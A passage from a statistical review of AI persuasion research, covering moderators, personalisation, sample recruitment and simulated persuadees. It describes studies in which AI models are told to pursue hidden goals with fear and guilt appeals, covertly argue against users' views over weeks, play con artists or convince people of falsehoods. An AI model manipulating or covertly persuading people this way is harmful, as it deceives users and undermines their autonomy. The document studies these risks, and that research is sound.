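Knowledge makes no difference to the AI's effect in scenario 1, but in scenario 2 the AI moves less knowledgeable people 6 points further than more knowledgeable people. We can only tell which scenario is closer to the truth by comparing the results with the control group.

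Comparing AI with human persuaders also limits what we can learn from the 12 characteristics that made no significant difference. If young people moved 5 points more than old people whether an AI or a human was persuading them, the gap between the AI's effect and the human's would be the same in both age groups. The experiments could therefore find no moderators of that gap even if some people were far more susceptible to persuasion than others.

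The AI's advantage over humans seems fairly even across the groups examined. A difference of 1.6 points between people who knew more and people who knew less was significant at p < .001, which implies a standard error of at most about half a point. If the other tests were similarly precise, they would probably have detected a characteristic that changed the advantage by 2 points.

### Moderators of the AI's own effect

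*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares AIs with each other instead of with humans, so general susceptibility does not cancel out. Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each one, they were randomly assigned to one of six conditions:

- an AI told to argue the conservative side, or one told to argue the liberal side
- a conservative-leaning or liberal-leaning AI that simply discussed the topic
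- an AI told to present both sides
- no conversation

Conversations lasted three minutes, after which participants chose "support" or "oppose".

An AI told to argue the conservative side multiplied the odds of a conservative answer by 2.16, and one told to argue the liberal side multiplied them by 0.65. AIs that only discussed the topic had no detectable effect.

The researchers preregistered six moderators: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, variety of news sources, and whether the AI argued against the participant's own party. They tested each in the steered conversations, the natural ones, and both combined.

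None of the first five was significant after correction for the number of tests. Interest in politics appeared to increase persuasion in natural conversations (p = .038) and reduce it in steered ones (p = .049). Belief in the AI's neutrality showed a similar reversal. The researchers treated these results as noise, which seems right, particularly since the natural conversations had no average effect.

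But the study could have missed a substantial moderator. The gap between the two steered AIs is about 1.2 in log-odds. The published p-values imply that the estimates for political interest and perceived neutrality in steered conversations had standard errors of about 0.13. If a characteristic reduced the gap to about 0.8 for people one standard deviation below average and raised it to about 1.6 for people one standard deviation above, the study would have had about a one in eight chance of missing it, even before the correction.

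The sixth moderator did remain significant after correction when the researchers combined both kinds of conversation. People moved about 6 percentage points less when the AI argued against their own party (corrected p = .037). The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot result had been in the opposite direction. The result was also not significant after correction in either kind of conversation alone, so they said it needs replication.

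This result, if it holds up, may be compatible with studies that find larger effects among opponents, because the studies measured different outcomes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average attitude shift was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position. Someone who goes from 5 to 35 on a 0 to 100 scale has moved 30 points but would choose "oppose" both times. People whose party opposes a proposal may more often start that far from the middle.

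### What personalisation can reveal

If people respond very differently to different arguments, an AI should be much more persuasive when it knows whom it is talking to. The Levers study, which had 76,977 participants, tested this in three ways. The researchers gave the AI the participant's initial rating and written reasons, trained it on conversations that included personal details, or used a second model to pick the most promising of 12 or more possible replies for that participant. The personal details included age, gender, education, political views and trust in AI.

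Attitudes shifted by 8.5 points without personalisation, and personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the studies. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

The researchers concluded that their findings support theories in which people's responses vary little and challenge theories in which they vary a lot. This is reasonable for one kind of variation, which is whether different people respond best to different messages. It doesn't apply to differences in how easily people are moved by any message, as this invented example shows:

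| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Gain from choosing the best message for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, half the people | 20 | 20 | |
| Population A, the other half | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Population B, half the people | 14 | 8 | |
| Population B, the other half | 8 | 14 | 3 |

Both messages have an average effect of 11 points in each population. People in population A differ a lot in susceptibility, but personalising the message doesn't help there because the same message is best for everyone. An AI could use personal details to choose *whom* to talk to in population A, but the experiment didn't test that.

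Even for differences in which message works best, a small gain has two possible explanations. Suppose there are two equally good messages on average, and the difference between their effects on a given person follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the AI's prediction of that difference has a correlation of r with the truth, choosing a message for each person gains

0.4 × r × s

points on average. A gain of 0.43 points could mean that the AI predicts perfectly and the differences are tiny, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. It could also mean that the differences are large, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the AI's predictions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A person's age, party and education may simply be poor clues to which argument will work.

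The comparison group also had some personalisation, because in a conversation people object, ask questions and explain what matters to them, and any chatbot can respond to that. The 0.43 points are the extra benefit of having information about the person in advance, or of training that uses it, so they probably understate how much adapting to the person helps.

The small gain is still good evidence against the common worry that an AI becomes far more persuasive once it has a demographic profile of its target, but it is much weaker evidence on whether some people are unusually easy to persuade.

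### Similar effects or a susceptible few?

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues that persuasive information moves people from different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount, even when the groups disagree strongly. The typical effect is small, about 5 percentage points. Coppock distinguishes a strong form of this claim, that the effect is identical for everyone, from a weak form, that persuasion never backfires. The strong form is easy to refute, so the book defends approximate similarity instead. It finds no group that moved opposite to the intended direction in any of its experiments.

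The claim applies to facts and arguments but not to group cues, such as learning which party supports a bill. Such cues can push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

The opposing view is that averages hide a minority of very susceptible people. Talk2AI takes a version of this view, concluding that AI can persuade only psychologically susceptible people. If that is right, a modest average effect could conceal serious harm to a few people.

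These views conflict less than they seem to, because Coppock's evidence is about the average effect in each group, while the other view is about individuals within those groups. If an AI moved one in ten Democrats and one in ten Republicans by 50 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 5 points in both parties, as Coppock would predict, but all of it would come from the susceptible tenth.

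Researchers with ratings from before and after could easily detect such an extreme case, though. If changes in the control group's ratings had a standard deviation of 12 points, the changes among people who talked to the AI would have a standard deviation of about 19, as long as the AI's effect on each person was unrelated to how much their rating would have changed anyway. A milder version, in which some people are two or three times as susceptible as others, would be harder to distinguish from noise.

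Low statistical power is a problem for the similar-effects view, which relies partly on not finding differences. If an experiment estimates an average effect with a standard error of 1 point, the difference between the effects in two halves of the sample has a standard error of 2 points. That difference would have to be about 5.6 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the whole effect of a typical message. Finding no significant difference in such an experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the effects are similar.

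One of Coppock's own examples is open to interpretation. People read an opinion piece by a Republican senator in favour of a flat tax, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among online workers, Republicans moved by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Coppock reads this as parallel persuasion, because both groups moved in the same direction by amounts of a similar order. But Republicans moved about twice as far, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (standard errors 0.20 and 0.15, p ≈ .02). The article named the author's party, which may have made it more persuasive to Republicans. Among policy professionals, the effects were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, but the standard errors were too large to tell whether the effects were equal or one was twice the other.

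Coppock notes that in a very large experiment, the difference between effects of 3 and 5 points would be statistically significant even if it had no political importance. Testing many groups can also lead a researcher to mistake a chance result for a susceptible group. If there are no real differences, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 50% chance of producing at least one significant result.

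Researchers mostly test moderators that surveys already collect, such as age, party and education. If these don't predict who is easily persuaded, each group will contain a similar mix of susceptible and resistant people, and the average effects will look alike. The unexplained differences between Talk2AI's participants give some reason to suspect this, though they partly reflect how people use rating scales. A hidden susceptible group is also hard to rule out by testing moderators, because there could always be an unmeasured trait that identifies it.

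Repeated conversations with the same people would be a better test of how much the effect varies from person to person. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants discussed several issues, and the data are public, so researchers could run this test without a new experiment.

Whether effects count as similar also depends on the scale. Coppock illustrates this with polls on same-sex marriage from 2001 to 2019. Support rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, but relative to where each group started, it rose by 65% among Democrats and 76% among Republicans. In AI persuasion, starting attitude looks like a strong moderator when effects are measured in points, but it might not be one at all when they are measured as a share of headroom, the room each person has left to move. In the Levers study, initial opponents moved about 1.6 times as far as the average participant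 in both the typical condition and the most persuasive conditions, but the gap between them grew from 5.8 to 10.2 points. In the most persuasive conditions, opponents moved by 26.1 points and the average participant by 15.9.

The claim that persuasion rarely backfires depends less on these choices, because a group that moves towards the persuader in points will usually do so on other reasonable scales. But this claim is also about averages. In the example at the start of this section, 50% switched with the AI and 10% without it. The result could have been the same even if the AI had stopped one person in ten from switching.

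## How recruitment changes the result

If an AI persuades some people much more than others, its average effect in an experiment depends on who takes part. Participants have usually joined an online panel, accepted a paid task, passed attention checks and finished the conversation. Most of the voters or shoppers researchers want to learn about have done none of these things.

### From the population to the analysed sample

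Many studies recruit through Prolific, a company that pays a pool of volunteers to take online surveys. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put its active users in the United States at around 110,000, or about one American adult in 2,400. Further losses follow at every step:

| Who drops out | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
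| People who never join a panel | Before random assignment | Limits whom the result applies to |
| Panel members who ignore the task | Before | Limits whom the result applies to |
| People who fail an early attention check | Before | Limits whom the result applies to |
| People who quit during the conversation | After | Can also bias the comparison |
| People who fail a late attention check | After | Can also bias the comparison |
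| People who skip the follow-up survey | After | Can also bias the comparison |

Losses before random assignment can't make one group easier to persuade than another. After assignment, the AI itself can affect who stays.

An AI that has no effect can appear persuasive if people who never switch answers drop out. If half the participants switch 40% of the time and the other half never switch, the true switching rate is 20% with or without the AI. But if half of the people who never switch get irritated by the AI and quit, 75 of every 100 participants remain and 20 of them switch, which is 27%. Compared with the 20% who switch without the AI, the estimated effect would be 7 percentage points.

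Equal dropout rates don't guarantee that the AI and control groups stay comparable. For example, 10% of the AI group might leave because they dislike being lectured, while 10% of the control group leave because a video bores them. It's safer to run attention checks before assignment and then analyse everyone assigned. If researchers drop people who typed only a few words to the AI, they can't identify and drop the people in the control group who would have done the same.

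Follow-up surveys lose many participants. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 5,198 people took part and 3,412, about two thirds, returned five weeks later. Straight after a chat with the AI, the share supporting lower college fees for undocumented immigrants was about 13 percentage points higher than in the control group. At the follow-up, it was about 5 points higher among those who returned.

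Recruitment can also bias a comparison if the groups start with different kinds of workers. Chen and colleagues point out that in a 2024 persuasion test by the AI company Anthropic, people who read human-written arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than people who read AI-written ones. Someone who has already rated several arguments may respond differently to the next one, whether a human or an AI wrote it.

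### Google DeepMind's study in three countries

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom (3,590 people), the United States (3,749) and India (2,762).

Participants first gave a view from 0 to 100 on a policy, on how to split money between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements. They then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

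- an AI with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt
- an AI with the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, which the researchers told not to deceive people or invent facts
- a set of cards to flip over, with arguments that also favoured one side

The conversations lasted at least five turns. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment. In the others, they could ask to see an adviser, and could invest bonus money in their chosen strategy or give some up for a trial of the supplement.

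Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "flipped" if someone who started out opposed to the AI's side crossed the midpoint. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who started out neutral or on the AI's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Here are the rates with the cards and with the explicitly manipulative AI, calculated from the published counts, with the published odds ratios in brackets:

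| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47% → 56% (1.46) | 17% → 49% (4.76) | 58% → 59% (1.04) |
| Belief flipped | 31% → 49% (2.10) | 35% → 65% (3.44) | 46% → 55% (1.42) |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 34% → 40% (1.34) | 17% → 20% (1.20) | 20% → 21% (1.07) |
| Committed money | 12% → 15% (1.25) | 52% → 62% (1.52) | 10% → 11% (1.16) |

In health, only the effect on flipped beliefs was statistically significant. The effects on donations in the policy experiments and on seeking advice in finance weren't clearly different from zero.

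The AI without instructions to manipulate did about as well in policy and slightly worse in finance. In health, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did (50% compared with 58%). In the policy experiments, where the researchers counted manipulative tactics, 30.3% of the explicitly manipulative AI's messages contained one, compared with 8.8% of the other AI's. But similar shares of opponents flipped (49% and 46%).

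People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the AI appealed to guilt or fear. The AI may have used these tactics because people were already resisting, so this doesn't show that the tactics backfire.

#### Domains

When the AI tried to strengthen beliefs in finance, its success rate was 49%, lower than in policy or health. Its odds ratio was still far higher in finance because the cards there worked on only 17% of people. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. The health cards imitated reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards imitated analysts' opinions, and people may find another customer's experience more convincing.

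The baseline can't explain all of the difference between domains, because the AI flipped more beliefs in finance than in the other domains even in absolute terms. People may have held weaker views about two funds they had just heard of than about facial recognition or private schools. Each domain also had its own participants, so the samples may have differed.

The finance experiments had 1,020 people in the card group and about 1,145 in each AI group. If the software assigned people in equal thirds, chance would produce an imbalance this large only about 1% of the time. Uneven dropout, uneven exclusions or a small flaw in the assignment could explain it. Adding 125 people to the card group would make the numbers equal. Even if all of them had invested the bonus, the card group's investment rate would rise only from 52% to 57%, compared with 62% in the explicitly manipulative AI group. Uneven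 numbers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

#### Countries

The odds ratios combine the three countries, and the comparisons between countries combine the three conditions, so neither gives the AI's effect in India or in the UK.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although their beliefs strengthened less often. UK and US participants differed from each other in only five of 12 comparisons.

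These differences between countries combine people who read cards with people who talked to the AI. If 30% of Indians and 10% of Britons donated whether they had read cards or talked to the AI, the pooled rates would differ by 20 percentage points even though the AI had no effect in either country. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not apply in another. That may be true, but their tests only show that people's responses differ between countries, and don't establish that the AI's effect does.

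The differences in responses could have several causes besides nationality. Indian participants discussed Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with direct payments. Their funds had different names and expected returns from those shown to UK and US participants, and their bonuses were different amounts. The acknowledgements list one group of people for collecting the data in India and another person for the data in the UK and the US, so recruitment may have differed too.

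The British and American versions both included a proposal to let police use live facial recognition, so comparing the AI's effect on that policy would remove one of these differences. But the samples are small for such comparisons. In the policy experiments, only about 150 to 180 people per condition in each country started out opposed to the side being argued. By a rough calculation, the study could reliably detect a difference between two countries' effects on flipped beliefs only if it were about 20 percentage points or more.

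### Reweighting a sample

When researchers know how a sample differs from the population, they can correct for it:

population effect = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × effect in that group)

Suppose an AI shifts people who trust AI by 12 points and people who don't by 4. On a panel where 30% trust AI, the average effect is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 points. If 60% of the population trust AI, the population effect is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 points.

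Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies more on the smaller group in the sample. If the panel sample has 1,000 people and their ratings are equally noisy in both groups, the standard error rises as much as if the researchers had recruited only 700.

The correction relies on three assumptions:

- The researchers have measured every characteristic that affects both who takes part and how far the AI moves them. Census figures usually include age and sex, but not trust in AI or initial opinion on a policy.
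- The sample includes people from every group. No weight can recover the effect on people who never go online if the panel contains none of them.
- The effect within each group is the same on and off the panel. People who join panels may be more willing to read long messages than others who trust AI just as much.

When the third assumption fails, reweighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose the AI would shift people outside the panel by 9 points if they trust AI and by 3 if they don't. The true population effect would then be 6.6 points, so the uncorrected estimate of 6.4 would be almost right and the corrected estimate of 8.8 would be much too high.

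If all groups respond about equally, their shares of the sample hardly affect the average result. Evidence that effects are similar across demographic groups therefore makes cheap online samples more trustworthy.

### How well online samples represent everyone else

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples with repeats on convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Earlier work had found that average effects were usually similar in the two kinds of sample. This could be because effects varied little between people, or because they varied a lot in ways unrelated to who joined the convenience sample. Using over 100,000 responses, Coppock and colleagues found that subgroups mostly responded alike, which supports the first explanation.

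Inattentive participants can make the measured effect smaller, because someone who doesn't read a message can't be persuaded by it. In *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) repeated 12 older experiments on an online panel in 2020. The effects went in the same direction but were somewhat smaller, and the panel had an increased share of inattentive people.

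This evidence is reassuring about the choice between panels, but less so about AI conversations. Everyone in both kinds of sample had agreed to take a survey, so the comparison excludes people who refuse surveys. Talking with a chatbot also takes more effort than reading a paragraph, because people have to keep replying, and those willing to do so may be unusual in ways that didn't matter in the older experiments.

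Some survey responses now come from language models. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants from a popular online platform admitted using a language model to help answer open-ended questions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built a program that takes surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This result shows that such cheating is possible but doesn't measure how many panel members do it.

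It can be hard to tell whether participants wrote their own messages. In one conversation from the experiments by Chen and colleagues in December 2024, the participant's first two messages are formal, polished paragraphs about community resources and legal requirements, but the third reads "Yes i would be open to hearing more about why". The participant may have pasted the first two from a chatbot, or may have got tired of writing carefully.

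AI-written responses from participants can raise or lower a persuasion score. If one participant in ten is a language model whose answers shift by 30 points, while the humans' answers shift by 10, the measured average shift will be 12 points. If the language model's answers don't shift at all, the average will be 9. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the language models are in both groups and the treatment effect includes the persuading AI's effect on them.

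Akbulut and colleagues didn't allow participants to leave the browser window, to stop them from looking up the invented charities. This rule would also make it harder to paste text from another chatbot, but not to copy it from a phone.

### The 73 people who talked

Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a news feature in *Science*, says in its main text that 73 of about 8,000 people had at least two rounds of conversation with AI. Its key points are less careful and, like some other reports that year, claim that only 73 people were willing to discuss politics with AI.

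Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two.

Of the people who saw the advertisement, 0.9% had a conversation of at least two messages. Many of the others may have scrolled past without reading the offer, or distrusted a stranger promising a dollar, rather than refused to talk politics with an AI. The figure measures how well one advertisement recruited people. That is useful to a campaign planning to recruit the same way, but we can learn little from it about people who already use a chatbot.

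We can combine the response rate with the effect of a conversation:

effect per person invited = share who talk × effect on those who talk

If the 73 people had responded like the survey participants, whose support was still 5 percentage points higher after five weeks, the advertisement would have won about one lasting supporter for every 2,300 people who saw it. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because when Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta.

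The same paper is the source of another popular figure, that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, for example, Simon (2026) cites almost the same range as a sign that persuasion has become cheap. But the comparison depends on how much of each survey effect would remain in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this for video advertisements. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The paper used the 1% for video but assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

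With the median answer instead, the video would win a voter for about $7, far less than it would cost with the chatbot. The paper calls its calculation a bounding exercise and acknowledges both assumptions, but people who quote the result tend to leave them out.

The comparison may also be out of date, because the chatbots in those experiments were only about as persuasive as the advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer models outperform campaign advertisements once people are in the experiment. But a more persuasive model doesn't make people more likely to answer an advertisement.

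### Why effects might be smaller outside the laboratory

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people received access to a chatbot. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

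Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Recruitment can't explain this gap, because the researchers randomly assigned people from the same sample to each group. The most obvious difference between the groups is how much persuasion people received. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes might hardly ever mention economic policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The result measures how much this kind of hidden campaign achieves in practice, but we can't tell from it whether each hidden argument was weak or there were just very few.

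Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI's advantage over professionals carries over to the real world, but stresses how hard this is to know.

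Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that volunteers are easy to persuade because they have already agreed to pay attention, tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source and may not hold their views strongly. If so, laboratory studies overestimate the effect even on people who talk to an AI outside the lab.

The other reading is that the laboratory effect is about right for people who have a conversation with an AI, and that effects in the field are small because few people have one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also reports the donation experiment described earlier, which suggests that AI influences more than survey answers, although the donors were still paid participants.

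Both readings predict little visible influence on elections so far, so some of the evidence is less useful for choosing between them than it seems. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that sent voters AI-written text messages and got replies from 1.7% of them. Campaigns used such texts to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, support among the targeted voters would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

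Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A polling error that large would hide an effect of 0.2 points. Most of the money also went to advertisements, which can't answer a voter's objections, so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

The two readings lead to different predictions about people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. If the problem is reaching people, an AI they already consult could be as persuasive as in the laboratory, at least on subjects they bring up themselves. If volunteers are unusually easy to persuade, it would be less persuasive than in the laboratory. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants were choosing a book and the chatbot made its sales pitch while helping them, which is closer to this situation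 than a political debate is. Most of them chose a sponsored book, but they were also volunteers in a study.

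## When a language model stands in for the persuadee

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and volunteers may be easier to persuade than other people. Many evaluators therefore have a second language model play the persuadee. This lets them test every AI on the same persuadee and run as many conversations as they can afford. They can also test fraud and dangerous lies, which Dementaviciute and colleagues point out would be difficult or unethical to try on people.

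### One persuadee, many conversations

Holding a thousand conversations with one model under one prompt is more like talking to one unusual person a thousand times than surveying a thousand people. In the earlier imaginary population, an AI had an 82% chance of persuading the average person but persuaded only 75% of people overall. An evaluator who ran a thousand conversations with a perfect simulation of that average person would report 82%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. More conversations would shrink the margin but would not move the estimate toward 75%.

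A language model's susceptibility also depends heavily on the prompt, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like the average person. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had worked and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge every reply. The correct acceptance rate was therefore 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the author of the post, but only about 20% when it had to predict the author's reaction as an outside observer.

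Evaluators can create some variety by giving the model different personas, or descriptions of characters to play. But the evaluator then decides how much the simulated people differ, whereas a study of real people would measure how much they differ.

If each persuader had a single strength, as in the earlier simple model, this might not matter for rankings. A stronger AI would beat a weaker one with every persuadee, so tests on any persuadee would rank them correctly.

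### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1. Seven of the tests need a persuadee, and GPT-4.1 mini played it in all seven. The last column of this table shows how closely each test's ranking follows the models' general capability, measured by a knowledge test and an instruction-following test:

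| Task for the AI | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Increase support for a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| Get someone to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 |
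| Play a con artist and obtain money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| Convince someone of a factual falsehood | Manipulative | −0.57 |
| Defend a wrong answer in a group debate | Manipulative | Not calculated |

The researchers compared the tests using rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The debate test was too noisy to rank the models reliably. Among the other eight, the average correlation was 0.25, and correcting for noise raised it only to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

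Agreement was weakest among the five models that the researchers ran through their providers' services, with an average correlation of 0.00. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but this group includes the most capable models, and regulators care most about models like these.

How models rank seems to depend on the type of task. The five rational tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three reliable manipulative tests were almost uncorrelated with one another (0.03) and with the rational tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. However, the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and the difference was no longer significant after correcting for this (p = 0.39).

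Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play the codeword game at all, and the researchers scored each refusal as a failure to persuade. Leaving out refusals and empty responses raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

Some models also refuse indirectly. When asked to argue for a falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it instead in 64% of its texts. When the model did support the falsehood, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. This suggests a strong ability to mislead, though GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported mainly the falsehoods that were easiest to defend, which would make the comparison less fair.

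These refusals would also have lowered the scores in a study with human persuadees. Differences between persuadee models can't explain the disagreement either, since every test that needed a persuadee used the same model. The nine tests therefore mostly show how much the choice of task matters. A separate set of checks is more informative about the simulated persuadee.

### Reliable scores can still be wrong about people

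Dementaviciute and colleagues measured a test's reliability by splitting its items into two random halves and checking whether both halves ranked the models alike. For the eight reliable tests, the correlations were excellent, between 0.82 and 0.99. But the same persuadee or judge scores both halves, so any quirk it has will affect both. If a simulated persuadee is always persuaded by long messages, AIs that write long messages will do well in both halves and in every repeat of the test.

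The meat test shows that a score can be reliable even when it combines conflicting rankings. Its simulated persuadee had two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard. The combined score had a reliability of 0.82, but the rankings from the two personas had a correlation of −0.30. Both halves of the data contained the same mixture of personas, so they produced similar combined rankings, even though the combined ranking described neither persona well.

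The correlation of −0.30 between the two rankings is strong evidence against all persuadees ranking the AIs in the same order. But with only fifteen models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance if the rankings were unrelated, so we can't conclude that the best persuaders of one persona are the worst persuaders of the other.

The researchers also repeated two of the tests with a Claude model as the persuadee. The new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.77 and 0.83. Repeating part of each test with the original persuadee gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so switching models changed the rankings about as much as running the test again.

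That is reassuring only if language models don't share quirks. Chen, Chen and Li measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was between 0.19 and 0.55 for pairs of models, but only between 0.08 and 0.18 for a model and the people who wrote the posts. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Yet seven of the eight models gave the same verdict at least 86% of the time when the researchers reran them.

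Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the models knew nothing about the authors beyond their posts, and another person might not have predicted their reactions much better. But the models also responded to different features of the replies than people did. Replies with new content were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. An AI that raises new points could therefore score badly with many simulated persuadees and still do well with people.

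### Tracking beliefs during a conversation

Researchers can try to build a more realistic persuadee by studying how people's beliefs change during a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called PersuasionTrace. Participants talked with GPT-5 and rated their agreement with a claim before the conversation, after each GPT-5 message, and after the conversation.

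The study divided 255 people among several small experiments. Its main finding about differences between people comes from 84 participants who discussed whether social media are making people stupid. An algorithm sorted them into a group of 44 who moved about 4 points on average and a group of 40 who moved about 44 points. The second group moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

The researchers used an algorithm that divides any data into as many groups as they request, even if people vary smoothly, so these groups don't show that people are either resistant or susceptible. People who initially agreed more with the claim were also more likely to be in the group that moved a lot. GPT-5 argued against the claim if they agreed with it, so those who agreed strongly had more room to move. Each person also had only one conversation, which isn't enough to measure susceptibility.

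Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For each claim, the network contains three or four related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message into arguments and rates their relevance and strength. The simulator then adjusts the odds of the related beliefs, which changes the probability of the main claim. For example, an argument that multiplies the odds of a related belief by 1.3 raises that belief's probability from 50% to 57%. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

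The researchers compared this Bayesian simulator with two ordinary ones, in which a language model played the persuadee with or without a description of the related beliefs. The ordinary simulators behaved strangely. One went from 1% to 93% support for giving felons back the right to vote, but stayed at 99% when the AI argued the other way. The two moved 8 and 10 points further when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave arguments. The Bayesian simulator moved 7 points less in response to repetition than to arguments.

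The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. When the researchers compared this repetitive persuader with five advanced AIs, it ranked first with one ordinary simulator, second with the other and last with the Bayesian one. No human participants talked to the repetitive persuader, but people seem unlikely to find it more convincing than most advanced AIs.

The Bayesian simulator scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 64 to 65 for the ordinary simulators. But a language model, GPT-5.4, gave these scores after reading the conversations and belief ratings, so they show that the simulator resembles what GPT-5.4 rates as human-like. The human score came from only 32 participants.

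A more direct test compared the simulators' results with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was practically the same: 0.143 for the Bayesian simulator and 0.145 for both ordinary ones. The data covered only the claim about social media, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot. We also can't use the simulator to learn how people vary in their response to logic, emotion and authority, because the researchers built in three types of persuadee, each responding to only one of these.

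### Real, simulated and synthetic participants

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested the same messages on people and on a language model standing in for them. About 1,200 American adults read a text or chatted with an AI that encouraged more environmentally friendly behavior. The language model then played 1,200 "simulated" participants based on the real people's profiles and 1,200 "synthetic" participants with invented profiles.

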